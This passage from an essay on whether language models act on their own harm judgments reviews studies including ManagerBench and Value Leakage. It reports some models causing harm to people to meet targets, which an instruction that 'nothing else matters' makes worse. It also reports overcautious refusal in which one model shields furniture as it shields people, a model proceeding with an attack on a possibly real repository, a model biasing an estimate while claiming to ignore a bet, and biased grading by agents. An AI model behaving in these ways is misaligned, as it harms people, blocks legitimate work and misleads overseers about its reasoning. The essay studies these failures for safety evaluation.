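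An error of 45 percent would hardly matter for the hospital, where the learned score is wrong by a factor of 100,000. But hotel prices are an easy subject, since they cover a narrow range and appear all over the internet. Errors could be much larger for outcomes that nobody buys or sells. Ford and colleagues also point out that people are inconsistent about prices, and they didn't test whether models are less consistent. They advise checking a model's answers against human judgments where possible.

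### Do these values affect what models do?

Whether a model's values motivate its behavior matters a great deal if a developer hopes that an agent will be careful because it ranks disasters last, but not if the model only labels data.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit the utilities of seven models in four domains: lives saved by religion, lives saved by country, animals saved, and government policies. Each of the 28 fits predicted new choices well, with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent.

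The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. According to the prompt, these were competition entries, and a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In each of 8,400 pairs of prompts, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman ran separate tests to check that prompts could change the quality of the writing at all.

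| Prompt | Compared with | How often its writing won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent is indistinguishable from chance. Larger utility gaps didn't raise it, and models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. The appeals to do well did improve the writing, so the models could write better and the judges could detect it.

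Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model has goals it will work towards. That seems right for effort on writing tasks, but an agent protects an archive mainly by choosing the right command, not by trying harder. The models did write worse when the outcome was plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available.

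Other experiments with real choices also give mixed results. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found stronger and more coherent preferences in more capable models, but these were between kinds of work, not harms. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the final round of several games, when there were no future moves to plan for. The predictions were wrong most consistently about how much money the models would win for themselves.

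### Rating a harm and avoiding it

*ManagerBench* makes models choose between meeting a target and avoiding harm to people, and shows how far those choices follow the models' own judgments of harm. In a control set, the only harm is to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager should choose to meet the target. Models and people also rated which option was more harmful, on a scale where 1 means the option that meets the target is much more harmful and 4 means there is no difference. People's average rating for the main scenarios was 2.14.

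| Model | Harm rating | Avoided harming people | Met the target when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.07 | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 1.83 | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 96% | 13% |

Qwen3-8B rated the harm as more serious than any other model did, yet chose to cause the harm 93 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest rating and almost always avoided the harm. But it protected furniture nearly as reliably as it protected people, so its good score probably reflects general caution more than a judgment of severity. Such an agent would keep the hospital's archive safe but might also refuse to delete a duplicate file.

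Severity did have some influence. Every model avoided harm more often in the scenarios in the table than in ones that people rated as less harmful, and more often as the share of people affected rose. But adding an instruction that told the model to achieve its goal and that "nothing else matters" cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of avoiding harm from 56 percent to under 1 percent, and GPT-5's from 87 to 76 percent, even though the instruction contained no new information about the harm.

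The scenarios involve harms such as minor injuries, identity theft and eviction, so they can't show whether a model would treat a catastrophe as thousands of times worse than these. The researchers ran these tests in August and September 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones in the table. But a more capable model may still fail to act on its judgments. When Anthropic replayed Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software repository in 2026, the model often acknowledged that its target might be real and went ahead anyway.

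### Checking one model against another

A developer could have one model score the severity of 10,000 outcomes, train a reward model on those scores, and use another model to check the result. If all three agree, it may only be because they learned from similar text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. If that data leads models to treat a million deaths as only slightly worse than a thousand, the check won't catch the mistake.

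Their own attempt to change a model's values shows how easily this can happen. They trained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger Llama model played all the citizens using profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Training can evidently transfer preferences from one model to another, but no actual citizen voted, so the result doesn't show that the preferences were any closer to the public's.

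A judge's other preferences can also affect its scores. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had coding agents grade a file of answers. One model had written all the answers, but labels credited them to different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers credited to more capable models. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, also scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 above those labelled GPT-4o. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, OpenAI's agent.

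Numerical estimates shifted in the same way. In one test, a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate came out below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while writing that it was ignoring the bet. A model asked to rate a harm might likewise lower its rating if a high one would block something it favoured. Betley and colleagues caution that the biases they found were often small, and they didn't test severity ratings or high-stakes tasks.

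Human answers could provide an independent check on the model's scores. A developer could carefully interview a few people about 40 outcomes, using equivalence questions like those in public health, and use half of their answers to convert the scores into amounts of harm. The other half would show whether the conversion works for outcomes it wasn't fitted to. Some of the 40 outcomes would have to be catastrophes, because a good match on typos and minor injuries wouldn't show that the conversion works for a lost archive.

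People's answers also change with wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared annotators' harmfulness ratings for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. For 16.7 percent of annotators, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points, and the largest difference was 100. Technical wording had the most effect, in pairs about a nuclear reactor and about security research. Developers would therefore need to ask about each anchor in several ways before relying on it.

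A language model may be more useful for estimating what a disaster would cause than for deciding how bad it would be. It could estimate how many of the hospital's 200,000 patients would need repeat tests, miss a diagnosis or receive the wrong drug. People would still judge how bad each outcome is for one patient. The developer could check the model's estimates against what happened when other hospitals lost their records.
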